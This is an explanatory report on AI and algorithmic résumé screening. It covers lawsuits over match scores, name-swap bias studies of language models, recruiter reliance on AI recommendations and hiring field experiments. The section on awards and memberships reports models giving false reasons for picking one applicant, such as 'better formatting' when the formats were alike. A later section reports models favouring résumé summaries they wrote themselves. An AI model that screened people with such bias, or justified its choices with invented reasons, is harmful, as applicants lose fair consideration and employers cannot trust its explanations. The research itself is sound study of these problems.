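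The reports include a match score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, which employers can use to rank applicants. The lawyers rely on a post by an Eightfold engineer to describe how the score is calculated. A language model first converts the applicant's profile and the job into embeddings, so that a machine-learning engineer at a financial-technology firm can count as similar to a data scientist at an insurer. The software then calculates features that compare the applicant with the job. A model combines these features into a prediction, using weights learned from tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes.

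Some of the alleged features are more directly related to the work than others. Overlap between the applicant's skills and those the job needs is an ordinary proxy for ability. The lawyers say the software also predicts the applicant's future job titles and estimates how likely she is to join a company like this one. They say it compares the "look and feel" of her past employers with that of the new one, and compares her with high-performing employees and the hiring manager. Joan has worked for a trucking company and a school district, so she might score lower on employer similarity when applying to a hospital, even if the payroll work were identical.

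According to the complaint, Eightfold ranks applicants by "likelihood of success". The plaintiffs' lawyers quote marketing material in which the company gives interviews, offers and hires as examples of the outcomes in its training data. A model trained on those outcomes would share the weakness of the "was hired" label. Eightfold may also use data on later performance, since one of its patent documents refers to candidates most likely to be "hired and successful".

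The plaintiffs object mainly to information that applicants did not supply. They say that Eightfold's privacy policy describes collecting professional data from sites such as LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow, and drawing inferences about a person's "preferences, characteristics, predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". They also allege that Eightfold gathered their social media profiles, location data and records of their internet and device activity. The lawyers make this last allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but lack direct knowledge. Evidence will have to establish what Eightfold collected about Kistler and Bhaumik and whether any of it affected their scores.

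### Whether a match score is a consumer report

The case against Eightfold depends mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law of 1970. The law's definition of a consumer report extends beyond credit records to information about a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life that a consumer reporting agency provides for use in deciding whether someone is eligible for a job. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply these reports to others. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and that its match score, with the profile behind it, is a consumer report.

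If the plaintiffs are right, an employer like Joan's hospital would have to tell her in a separate document that it was going to obtain a report, and get her authorisation. Before rejecting her because of the report, it would have to give her a copy and a description of her rights. Eightfold would have to get the employer to certify that it was complying with these rules, and follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. If Joan disputed anything in her report as inaccurate or incomplete, Eightfold would have to investigate and correct any errors.

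These rights would help if, for instance, the software had used an old online profile that listed Joan as a payroll clerk and omitted her promotion to lead clerk. Without a copy of the report, she would have no way of knowing about the error, and the same profile could lower her score at the next employer.

In its published material, Eightfold describes the match score as a comparison between a candidate and a job's requirements, "not a stand-alone score for a candidate". It could argue that it supplies a tool, much as Workday says it does, and that the score is a calculation for one employer about one vacancy, unlike a file on a person that an agency sells to anyone who asks. The plaintiffs can answer that the definition covers any information about a person's characteristics that helps decide eligibility for a job, which could easily include a score for one vacancy.

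The source of the data may decide the dispute. The plaintiffs rely on 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the act. In the bureau's view, a company that produces scores could be assembling or evaluating consumer information if it uses data from sources other than the employer receiving the score, such as public sources or its other customers. This would cover a profile of Joan compiled from outside sources. It might also cover a score calculated only from her résumé if Eightfold had trained the model on other people's careers, as many matching systems are trained. The guidance is the bureau's interpretation of the act, which the bureau can withdraw and a court may decline to follow.

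HR Dive described the case as ongoing in March 2026.

### What the plaintiffs would have to prove

In *Mobley*, the plaintiffs must identify a specific employment practice and show that it caused a significant disparate impact on a protected group. Lin has treated the whole AI recommendation system as the practice. The plaintiffs could therefore win without finding out whether the software gave any weight to Morehouse College, if they had good evidence that it recommended Black applicants less often and that differences in relevant qualifications did not explain this. Proof that the software can recognise Morehouse as a sign of race would not be enough without evidence that this affected its recommendations.

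The plaintiffs in *Kistler* have to show that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and that it supplied reports about them without following the rules. They don't need evidence of a proxy or of any difference between groups, so Eightfold could have broken the law even if its scores were perfectly fair and accurate.

Mobley wants the court to order changes to Workday's screening products and to award lost pay and other damages. Lin has said that an applicant seeking an order to stop the practice doesn't have to show that she would have got the job, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Damages might depend on each person's qualifications, so the court could decide them individually later.

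Kistler and Bhaumik also want a court order, but their financial claim is simpler. The California law they invoke sets a minimum award of $10,000, except in class actions. Federal law provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. If a million applicants each proved one wilful violation, the total would be between $100 million and $1 billion, and none of them would have to prove that they lost a job because of the score. That risk gives a company a strong reason to start sending notices, but not to change how it calculates the score.

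A right to correct errors also doesn't help when a proxy is accurate. Joan's 26-month gap is real, so she would have nothing to dispute. She could add that she had been caring for her mother, but the model might not use the explanation. An order in the Workday case could address the penalty for such a gap if it produced unlawful differences between groups, but it might do little for someone whose employer had matched her with the wrong profile.

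Disclosure could still help applicants bring a discrimination case. Thousands of reports together might show how often a system recommends older or disabled people, which a single report cannot. Workday's main argument for breaking up the age collective is that most of the 15,000 members cannot show that Workday's software ever scored them. If employers had been required to send applicants a copy of the result, the members would know whether they had been scored.

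## Language models as résumé screeners

An employer can screen applicants with a general-purpose language model without giving it any hiring records. The hospital would only have to paste Joan Pruitt's résumé and its advert for a payroll supervisor into a prompt and ask for a judgment. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies do this, although reliable figures are hard to get. The hospital's past hiring decisions would not directly influence the score. But the model learned from human writing and from its developer's later training, and either could affect how it responds to a name.

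Depending on the prompt, a language model may give a yes or no on one applicant, a score, a choice between two applicants, a ranked list or a summary for a recruiter. Other systems compare embeddings of the résumé and the job advert without producing a written answer.

A model that reads the full text could help Joan, because it can count her work on the food bank's accounts as experience and connect the 26-month gap with the line about her mother. But it can also infer from that line that she has been a carer, and estimate her age from the dates on her résumé.

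### Name-swap tests

A name-swap test changes only the name or another group signal on a résumé and compares the scores. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, using three embedding models built on the open Mistral-7B. They took 554 public résumés from nine occupations and added first names associated with Black or White men or women, always with the surname Williams. For each of 571 job descriptions, they selected the 10% of résumés whose embeddings were most similar to the description's and checked whether the groups appeared equally often in that selection.

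White names were significantly over-represented in 85% of the tests and Black names in about 9%. Male names did better in 52% and female names in 11%. White men's names ranked ahead of Black men's names in all 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. The 85% is a share of tests, not the rate at which White applicants beat identical Black applicants.

The result also depended on how common the names were. The White names were about five and a half times as common as the Black ones in a large collection of text, which matches the two groups' shares of the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan switched to White names that were about as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 52% of tests and White names in 22%. The models may therefore have been responding partly to rarity, which would still disadvantage an applicant with a rare name such as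 Latisha. The same models can look biased in either direction depending on the list of names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen language models that answer in words. For each of 6,006 adverts for entry-level US jobs they built four pairs of applicants, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model, acting as a hiring manager, had to answer yes or no on whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview. Only the pairs with different answers affect the gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the White applicant got a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so the gap was

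(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues put the gap among human recruiters at 1.6 points, based on the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters.

Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 percentage points (Llama 3.1 8B), and four showed no significant gap. The researchers compared men and women on thirteen of the fourteen models. Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku). The table gives both gaps for five models, in percentage points. A positive number means that White or male applicants did better.

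| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

A gap of this size matters more when the employer is more selective. If a model selects 60% of White applicants and 63% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for White applicants is 0.95. At rates of 5% and 8%, the same three-point gap gives a ratio of 0.63.

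Many of the fourteen models in the panel are small, cheap versions, and the newest dates from April 2026, so the results may not hold for each developer's most capable model. But an employer with thousands of résumés to process might well choose a cheap model. Castleman and colleagues tested some larger models by making them choose between two equally qualified applicants. In most cases the models chose White men least often, but GPT-5 chose all four groups at nearly equal rates.

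*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found a similar result with a larger set of 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. When the models had a clear job description to compare the résumé with, they showed little or no bias on average. The paper warns that a lack of significant differences does not make a model neutral.

### Why the results point in different directions

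GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in Gao and colleagues' panel, so the contrast between old and new models depends heavily on it. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train out bias first overshot, producing a preference for minority and female applicants, and later brought models closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this explanation: their race gap went from +2.1 points in 2023 to −0.6 in 2024, and was not significant in 2026. Castleman and colleagues also suspect over-correction. Neither study compared the same model with and without that training, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess.

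The prompt can affect screening decisions as much as the choice of model. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested prompts with details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details added, differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. Telling the models not to discriminate, which had seemed to work in simpler tests, no longer solved the problem. Editing the models' internal representations worked better. The study tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and newer ones may react differently.

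A model can treat applicants differently when it ranks them, even if it rates them the same. Suppose it gives two applicants who differ only in name 71 out of 100. If the employer then makes it choose one, a slight leaning towards one group's names could decide every such choice. In a preregistered study of hiring, lending and medical triage, Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant effect of names in any of 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), the choice between rating and ranking had effects comparable in size to the demographic ones.

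Which group a model favours also depends on what it is asked. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five older models to estimate a suitable salary for 2,484 public résumés, each in twelve versions covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got a higher average estimate, by between 1.0% and 2.8%. Yet when Gao and colleagues asked about interviews, nearly all the models from 2024 onwards favoured women or treated the sexes alike. DeepSeek's models favoured men in the salary study and women in the interview study. An employer that used a DeepSeek model for both tasks might interview slightly more women but offer them slightly lower salaries.

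Results also vary by job. Castleman and colleagues found that the disadvantage of White men shrank or reversed for a sales job that required German. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared scores for the same résumés with and without names. One Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant for a fraud-related job lower when the résumé had a name, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or White person. One Claude model scored a well-qualified human-resources applicant higher when the résumé had either a male or a female name. A test that only compared groups with each other could have missed these effects.

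Some of the variation may have little to do with race or sex. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that models that rank résumés by similarity could react as strongly to edits unrelated to any demographic group as to a change of name. If changing the name on a résumé moves it down 40 places, and changing an unimportant detail moves it down 35, the ranking is unreliable as well as possibly biased.

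### Awards, wording and other clues

Disability is easier to signal with an award or a membership than with a name. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) compared résumés that mentioned disability with ones that did not. Wilson and Caliskan report that ChatGPT ranked the résumés with a disability-related award highest in only 25% of cases. An award would normally help an applicant, so this is stronger evidence of a penalty than a low rank for a résumé with an employment gap. A version of the chatbot customised with diversity principles showed less of this bias.

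Awards and memberships can also reveal race or sex. Castleman and colleagues gave equally qualified applicants either a name that suggested race or sex or a line such as an award from a national association of Black professionals. The models could decline to choose, which was the right answer, but they generally did so less often when the clue was an award or membership than when it was a name. With these more explicit clues, models wrongly chose White men in 14% of comparisons and other applicants in an average of 24%. Some of the written reasons were false. For example, a model would rate two applicants as equally qualified and then choose one for "better formatting" when the formats were similar.

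Keita and colleagues' main test changed the name and the wording of each résumé together. The male versions used terms such as "decisive" and "technical lead", and the female versions used terms such as "empathetic" and "people manager". To separate the two effects, they ran a further experiment with 300 résumés that also paired the male name, title and pronouns with the female wording, and vice versa. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter.

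| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% |

Male-coded wording also raised the estimate for every model acting as a senior expert, while the name line had a significant effect only for Llama. Removing names would therefore have left much of the gap in place. However, a language model wrote the lists of stereotyped words, and the researchers did not check them with human readers. Real men and women may describe themselves more similarly than the lists suggest. Some of the phrases could also count as qualifications, since an employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager.

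Dialect is another clue in the writing itself. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Résumés are usually more formal than everyday speech, so the effect on real applications may be smaller.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a career gap or a particular college, and either effect would be harder to interpret than that of a name. Joan's name has no bearing on her payroll work, but a long gap might, so a test showing that a model penalises gaps would not settle whether the penalty is justified. An address is also hard to interpret because it indicates the length of the commute as well as the neighbourhood. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) classifies an applicant's name and state as proxies for a protected characteristic and treats education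 and experience as job-related, but a college could belong in either category.

### Résumés written by the screening model

Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés, which gives them an advantage unrelated to any protected characteristic. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had several models write a new one from the remaining text. Each model then compared its own summary with the human-written one and chose which was stronger.

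The researchers measure self-preference as the difference between how often a model picks its own summary and how often it picks the human one. After they controlled for features of the text such as length, tone and vocabulary, the difference for the five largest models was between 67% and 82%. If p is the probability that a model picks its own summary, GPT-4o's figure of 82% means that

p − (1 − p) = 0.82

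so p is 0.91. GPT-4o would choose its own summary about nine times in ten, where an impartial judge would choose it five times in ten. The smaller Mistral-7B had a difference of 28%.

A model's summary might be better in ways that these controls miss. Xu and colleagues therefore asked 18 people recruited online to judge pairs of summaries. The three models they checked, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, still consistently chose their own text when the judges thought the human-written summary was better. The judges were few and not necessarily recruiters. The models also saw only the two summaries, with no job advert or work history, so the wording had more influence than it would in a full application.

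The effect was weaker and less consistent when models compared their own summaries with those of other models. After the researchers controlled for quality, DeepSeek-V3 still favoured its own summaries over those of GPT-4o and Llama, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's over its own. An applicant would therefore gain most from using any model, and might gain a little more by correctly guessing which one the employer uses.

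Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each simulation, the model chose four of ten résumés, which were a human-written and a machine-written version for each of five people. The machine-written versions were between 23% and 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, which are close to Joan's work. If she writes her own summary, a rival with the same experience who uses the hospital's model to write theirs may beat her.

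Telling the models to ignore who had written the text reduced the difference from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama. Letting two very small models vote alongside GPT-4o reduced it further, to 30%. This second remedy may be less useful than it looks. If the two extra voters simply tossed coins, the majority would choose GPT-4o's own summary with probability

0.25 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.705

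and the difference would fall from 82% to 41%. Random votes would also halve GPT-4o's preference for better applicants. Before adopting the method, an employer should check whether the panel can still tell strong applications from weak ones.

### Applicants who adapt to the screener

Even a model that did not favour its own writing would lose information when applicants adapted to it. Suppose 100 people apply to the hospital and 50 of them could do the job. Before writing tools became common, 60% of the capable applicants and 20% of the others wrote a résumé that closely matched the advert. Of those 40 résumés, 30 came from capable people, so an applicant with a close match had a 75% chance of being capable, compared with 50% for all applicants.

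Now suppose that most applicants paste the advert into a language model and ask it to tailor their résumé. If 90% of the capable applicants and 80% of the others now fit the advert, 45 of the 85 well-fitted résumés come from capable people. The chance that a well-fitted résumé belongs to a capable applicant falls to 53%, barely better than the 50% from choosing at random. This can happen without anyone lying, because the tool can emphasise whatever experience an applicant has and describe it in the employer's words.

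Fit was once a proxy for ability because writing a résumé that matched the advert took some knowledge of the work. When a tool supplies the wording, the score mainly separates people who used the tool from people who didn't. Five capable applicants in the example still score poorly on fit, and the hospital might reject them for writing their own résumés. If it raised the cut-off to get a shorter list, applicants would have even more reason to imitate the advert closely.

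Writing help can also make an application more accurate. Joan lost a point in the keyword search because she did not use the phrase "multi-state payroll", and a writing tool would probably have suggested it. Xu and colleagues cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which writing help improved résumés and increased hiring. For someone whose experience is hard to recognise, better wording could correct an error in the score. But the same wording may appear on the résumé of someone with much less experience, which is a problem for the employer.

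### Matched résumés and real applicants

A name-swap test changes only the group signal, but real applicants differ in many other ways. Suppose a model ignores names and recommends 60% of applicants with a degree and 20% of those without one. A name-swap test would find no difference in its recommendations. But if half of the White applicants and a quarter of the Black applicants have degrees, the model recommends 40% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75.

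The experiments also lack data on how anyone performed in a job. Castleman and colleagues come closest to testing whether models choose well. They had Claude and Gemini write pairs of résumés in which one met an advert's requirements and the other was made stronger or weaker by adding or removing one to three qualifications. When the résumés differed by one qualification, GPT-5 picked the stronger one in 83% of Claude's pairs and 90% of Gemini's. When they differed by three, it did so in 98% and 99%. Llama 3.3 70B picked the stronger résumé in only 44% and 50% of pairs with one difference, mostly because it declined to choose.

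GPT-5 did well, but "stronger" here means meeting more of what the advert asks for. If the hospital's advert lists a bachelor's degree that the work does not need, a model that ranks Joan below a graduate is scored as correct. On real résumés from an online forum, edited in the same way, the models' accuracy was on average 9 percentage points lower than on the synthetic ones.

Wilson and Caliskan, Xu and colleagues, and Keita and colleagues all took their résumés from the same public dataset, a set of 2,484 from a website that helps people write résumés. Their results are not fully independent, since any peculiarity of the dataset could affect all three. Some of the models may also have seen these résumés in training.

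Commercial products add their own instructions, filters and sometimes further training, so a result for GPT-5 may not apply to a product built on it. The vendor or employer could run a name-swap test on the complete system, using its own job adverts and résumés from past applicants.

### Recruiters who see a recommendation

Employers often answer concerns about biased software by saying that a person makes the decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how much this protects against bias. They analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two White candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates had similar qualifications, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. The researchers invented the AI recommendations to control the bias in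 them.

Without recommendations, participants choosing for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner favoured the White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the software recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. With a more moderate bias, based on how embedding models had ranked résumés, participants' choices were almost the same as the software's. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices when the bias was severe.

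The software was easy to copy because the candidates were equally qualified. Participants lost nothing by following it, and had little reason to suspect bias after seeing only a few lists. People might resist more if the software recommended someone obviously worse. But participants did not always notice when a candidate was unqualified. In 345 of 2,300 trials, they chose the unqualified candidate even though the software never recommended that person, and the researchers excluded those trials.

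Most participants had little or no hiring experience. Professional recruiters may know the job better, but Glazko and colleagues cite research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI tended to accept inconsistent recommendations. Taking a test of unconscious associations before screening seemed to make participants choose less stereotypically, by about 13 percentage points in some comparisons, but none of those individual comparisons was statistically significant.

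A language model can also influence a recruiter by summarising the résumé. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million summaries that four models had written for résumés with different names. The facts hardly changed, but the evaluative language varied slightly with the name, mainly in the most extreme summaries. When another language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, changing the name sometimes helped applicants and sometimes harmed them. If it helped five applicants in a hundred and harmed five others, the average gap would be zero even though the name had changed the outcome for ten people.

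The participants in Wilson, Sim and colleagues' experiment could see all five résumés. But a recruiter at the hospital who opens only the 30 highest-ranked applications cannot correct a low score for Joan if she is ranked 140th.

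## Field experiments that assessed more than credentials

Matching systems don't always narrow the range of people an employer considers. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment in which a model trained on a company's hiring records advanced applicants with unconventional backgrounds whom the company's recruiters had passed over. On most measures, these applicants did better than the ones the recruiters chose.

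### A coin toss at the résumé stage

The company was hiring software engineers at one location. Its model learned from several hundred thousand applications made over four years, and predicted which applicants would receive an offer. It used only information on the résumé that a recruiter could also read, such as colleges, employers, job titles, skills and wording.

Over about a year, the model scored some 40,000 applications and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. The software randomly selected about half of these for a guaranteed interview and sent the rest to the recruiters as usual. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

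The recruiters interviewed about 50% of the tails group. The guarantee raised the rate by 30 percentage points in the heads group, where most of the applicants who were not interviewed had already withdrawn. The additional interviews went to applicants whom the model approved and the recruiters would have rejected. Cowgill divided the extra offers in the heads group by the extra interviews and found that 37% of these interviews led to offers.

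These applicants were 14% more likely to pass the interviews than those whom both the model and the recruiters approved, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. Lines of code are a crude measure of a programmer's work, but colleagues reviewed every contribution and the company did not reward volume. The gains came from applicants without a referral, prior experience or a degree from an elite college. The model also advanced more women and racial-minority applicants. Interviewers rated its choices about the same as the recruiters' for general aptitude but higher for leadership and cultural fit.

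The recruiters' ratings had some value alone, but they didn't help predict who would pass the interviews once Cowgill accounted for the model's score. Recruiters agreed with the model's recommendations 85% of the time when they knew about them and 60% of the time when they judged independently.

The study covers one job at one company, and the 2020 draft leaves some of the comparisons blank. Cowgill's CV of May 2026 does not list the study among selected publications or papers under review. The experiment tested only the 800 applicants whom the model rated highly, so it cannot show how many good engineers the model missed among the other 39,000.

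### How inconsistent recruiters helped the model

A model trained to predict offers should repeat the recruiters' preferences, as models trained on a "was hired" label usually do. Cowgill attributes the different result to the recruiters' inconsistency. They usually passed over unconventional applicants but sometimes interviewed one for reasons as arbitrary as mood, and the records showed how those interviews went.

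Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a conventional applicant, who has a 40% chance of passing the interview, and an unconventional one, who has a 60% chance. The recruiter picks the unconventional applicant 45% of the time. The records count anyone without an offer as a failure, including people who never had an interview, so the success rates in the training data are

unconventional: 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27

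conventional: 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22

The model therefore always selects the unconventional applicant, and the share of interviews that end in an offer rises from 49% to 60%. But if the recruiter picks the unconventional applicant only 30% of the time, the two rates become 0.18 and 0.28. The model then always selects the conventional applicant, without the exceptions the biased recruiter made, and that share falls from 46% to 40%.

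With these numbers, the model corrects the bias only if the recruiter picks the unconventional applicant more than 40% of the time. If the chances of passing were 80% and 20%, picking the unconventional applicant more than 20% of the time would be enough, because a larger difference in quality shows up in fewer interviews. The explanation assumes that recruiters make these exceptions at random. If they interview unconventional applicants only when something else about them is impressive, the records will make the whole group look better than it is.

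Cowgill also warns against judging a model by its weights alone. A model may give inexperience a negative weight and still help inexperienced applicants, if the recruiters it replaces penalised inexperience more heavily.

### Selective labels

The records in this example treat every rejected applicant as a failure, but leaving those applicants out would not solve the problem. Suppose 200 people with long employment gaps have applied to Joan Pruitt's hospital. It hired four, all with exceptional references, and three did well. The success rate for people with gaps is 1.5% if the software counts everyone else as a failure, and 75% if it uses only the people hired. Neither figure is a good estimate of how Joan would do, because the hospital has hardly ever employed an ordinary applicant with a gap.

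The hospital can learn how the applicants it usually rejects would have fared only by giving some of them a chance. Another ten years of records would not help if it kept hiring in the same way. Cowgill's coin toss gave this chance to people the recruiters would have rejected, but not to those the model rejected.

Sarah Bana suggests letting a random subset of applicants through. This would help, but many of them would be people whose prospects the employer can already predict well. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) propose instead choosing the people the employer would learn most from.

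### A bonus for uncertainty

Li and colleagues treat hiring as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Always playing the machine that has paid best so far may mean never finding a better one. An ordinary model trained on past outcomes behaves like that gambler. Their algorithm instead scores applicants on their statistical upside, which in its simplest form is

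score = predicted success + c × standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the prediction is, and c sets how much weight the employer gives to gaining information. When the prediction is the past success rate p among n similar people, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the hospital has interviewed 400 people who resemble a graduate with an unbroken career, and made offers to 120 of them. It has interviewed only 25 people who resemble Joan, and made offers to six. With c set at 2, the scores are:

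| | Predicted success | Standard error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate | 0.30 | 0.023 | 0.346 |
| Joan | 0.24 | 0.085 | 0.411 |

The graduate ranks first on predicted success alone, but the bonus puts Joan ahead. The bonus shrinks as the hospital interviews more people like her. If it interviews another 75 and the success rate stays at 24%, her score falls to 0.325 and the graduate overtakes her. If 29 of those 75 receive offers instead, the success rate for people like her rises to 35%, and she ranks ahead of the graduate even without a bonus.

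Li and colleagues applied their approach to records of professional-services recruiting at a Fortune 500 company. It selected a more diverse group than the company's own practice did, and the people it selected were more likely to be hired after an interview. A conventional model also improved the hiring rate, but Danielle Li said in a statement quoted by HR Dive that it did so while "virtually eliminating Black and Hispanic representation". The same résumés could therefore produce very different shortlists depending on whether the algorithm gave weight to uncertainty.

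However, this was a simulation on past applications. The researchers had to estimate how candidates would have done if the algorithm selected them but the company had never interviewed them, so selective labels complicate the evaluation as well as the training. In Cowgill's trial, such candidates did get interviews. A simulation also can't show whether managers would tolerate the weaker candidates that exploration inevitably produces at first. And because success meant being hired, the results are better evidence of who would please the interviewers than of who would do the job well.

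### Interviewing nearly everyone

The employer could also collect more information about each applicant. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines and does little screening before the interview. The firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and asked follow-up questions. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

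| Share of all applications assigned | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

The firm's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to be worse. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the improvement to better information. The voice agent covered an average of 6.8 of the 14 possible topics, while recruiters covered 5.5. Half of the agent's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews.

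Part of the difference may simply be that more applicants got to finish the AI interviews. The voice agent rarely ended an interview early because the applicant failed to meet a requirement, for instance by living too far away, whereas human recruiters did so more often. In both groups, about 82% of those who started work were still there a month later. Making more hires with similar retention is still useful to a firm that always has vacancies.

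In the revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. They now emphasise consistency, since interviews by many recruiters vary in ways unrelated to the applicant. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, notes that the trial involved one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. After the trial, Jabarian took an unpaid post as the firm's chief AI economist.

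Of the applicants who were offered a choice and made one, 78% chose the AI. Those who chose the AI had lower average scores on the language and analytical tests than those who chose a person. A matching system that recorded this choice could use it as another proxy for ability.

### Recorded interviews and the people who drop out

The voice agent held a conversation, but many employers instead ask applicants to record answers to fixed questions, which software or a recruiter assesses later. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for US technology jobs to different kinds of interview. In a comparison group that only had to confirm its interest, 85% did so. Of those invited to a live online interview, 68% took part, but only 40% of those invited to record answers completed them. Dropout was just as high among the quarter of applicants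 with the best résumé scores, and women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to finish. An employer that asks for more information may therefore choose from fewer people and lose many of the strongest applicants.

Completing an interview may itself act as a proxy. In *Better Together* (2025), an experiment on AI-assisted recruitment, only 1,108 of 4,323 applicants completed a 30-to-40-minute AI interview. According to the paper, finishing might indicate a stronger preference for the job. It might also indicate that an applicant has a quiet room and a free half-hour, and Joan would not always have had both while caring for her mother.

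Avery and colleagues also compared a commercial AI tool's scores for the transcripts of the 1,019 completed interviews with the assessments of four professional recruiters who watched or listened to the recordings. Men made up 48% of the AI's top quarter and 63% of the recruiters'. Members of under-represented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, made up 37% of the AI's top quarter and 30% of the recruiters'.

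A year later, the researchers checked LinkedIn to see who had found a new job or role. Each standard deviation increase in the AI score was associated with a 7.2-percentage-point higher chance of a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. This is some evidence that the AI score captured something the recruiters missed, but it is a weak basis for choosing one person over another. The AI score explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job (a correlation of about 0.14). A new job is also an indirect sign of ability, and if other employers used the same tool, the scores would be predictive partly because they had influenced who was hired.

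The recruiters' inconsistency resembles what Cowgill described. Their scores varied with the time of day, and their ratings of later answers followed their rating of the first much more closely than the AI's did. The AI had learned from more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. Combining so many judgments averages out one evaluator's temporary lapses, though it would not remove a prejudice that most of the experts shared.

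In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that evaluators rated women lower than men when they couldn't see applicants' AI scores, and that showing them the scores closed the gap.

### How well each method predicts performance

Industrial psychologists have pooled validity studies to compare degrees with interviews as guides to job performance, a comparison none of these trials makes directly. For many years most of them relied on a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens, 2022) lowered many of that review's figures.

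In a structured interview, the interviewer asks everyone the same job-related questions and scores the answers against the same guide. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer chooses the questions and how to judge the answers. In a work sample, the applicant does part of the job, such as correcting a payroll that contains errors. The last column of the table converts each validity into the chance that, of two random applicants, the one with the higher score would perform better, assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves.

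| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |
| Years of education | 0.10 | | 53% (1998 figure) |

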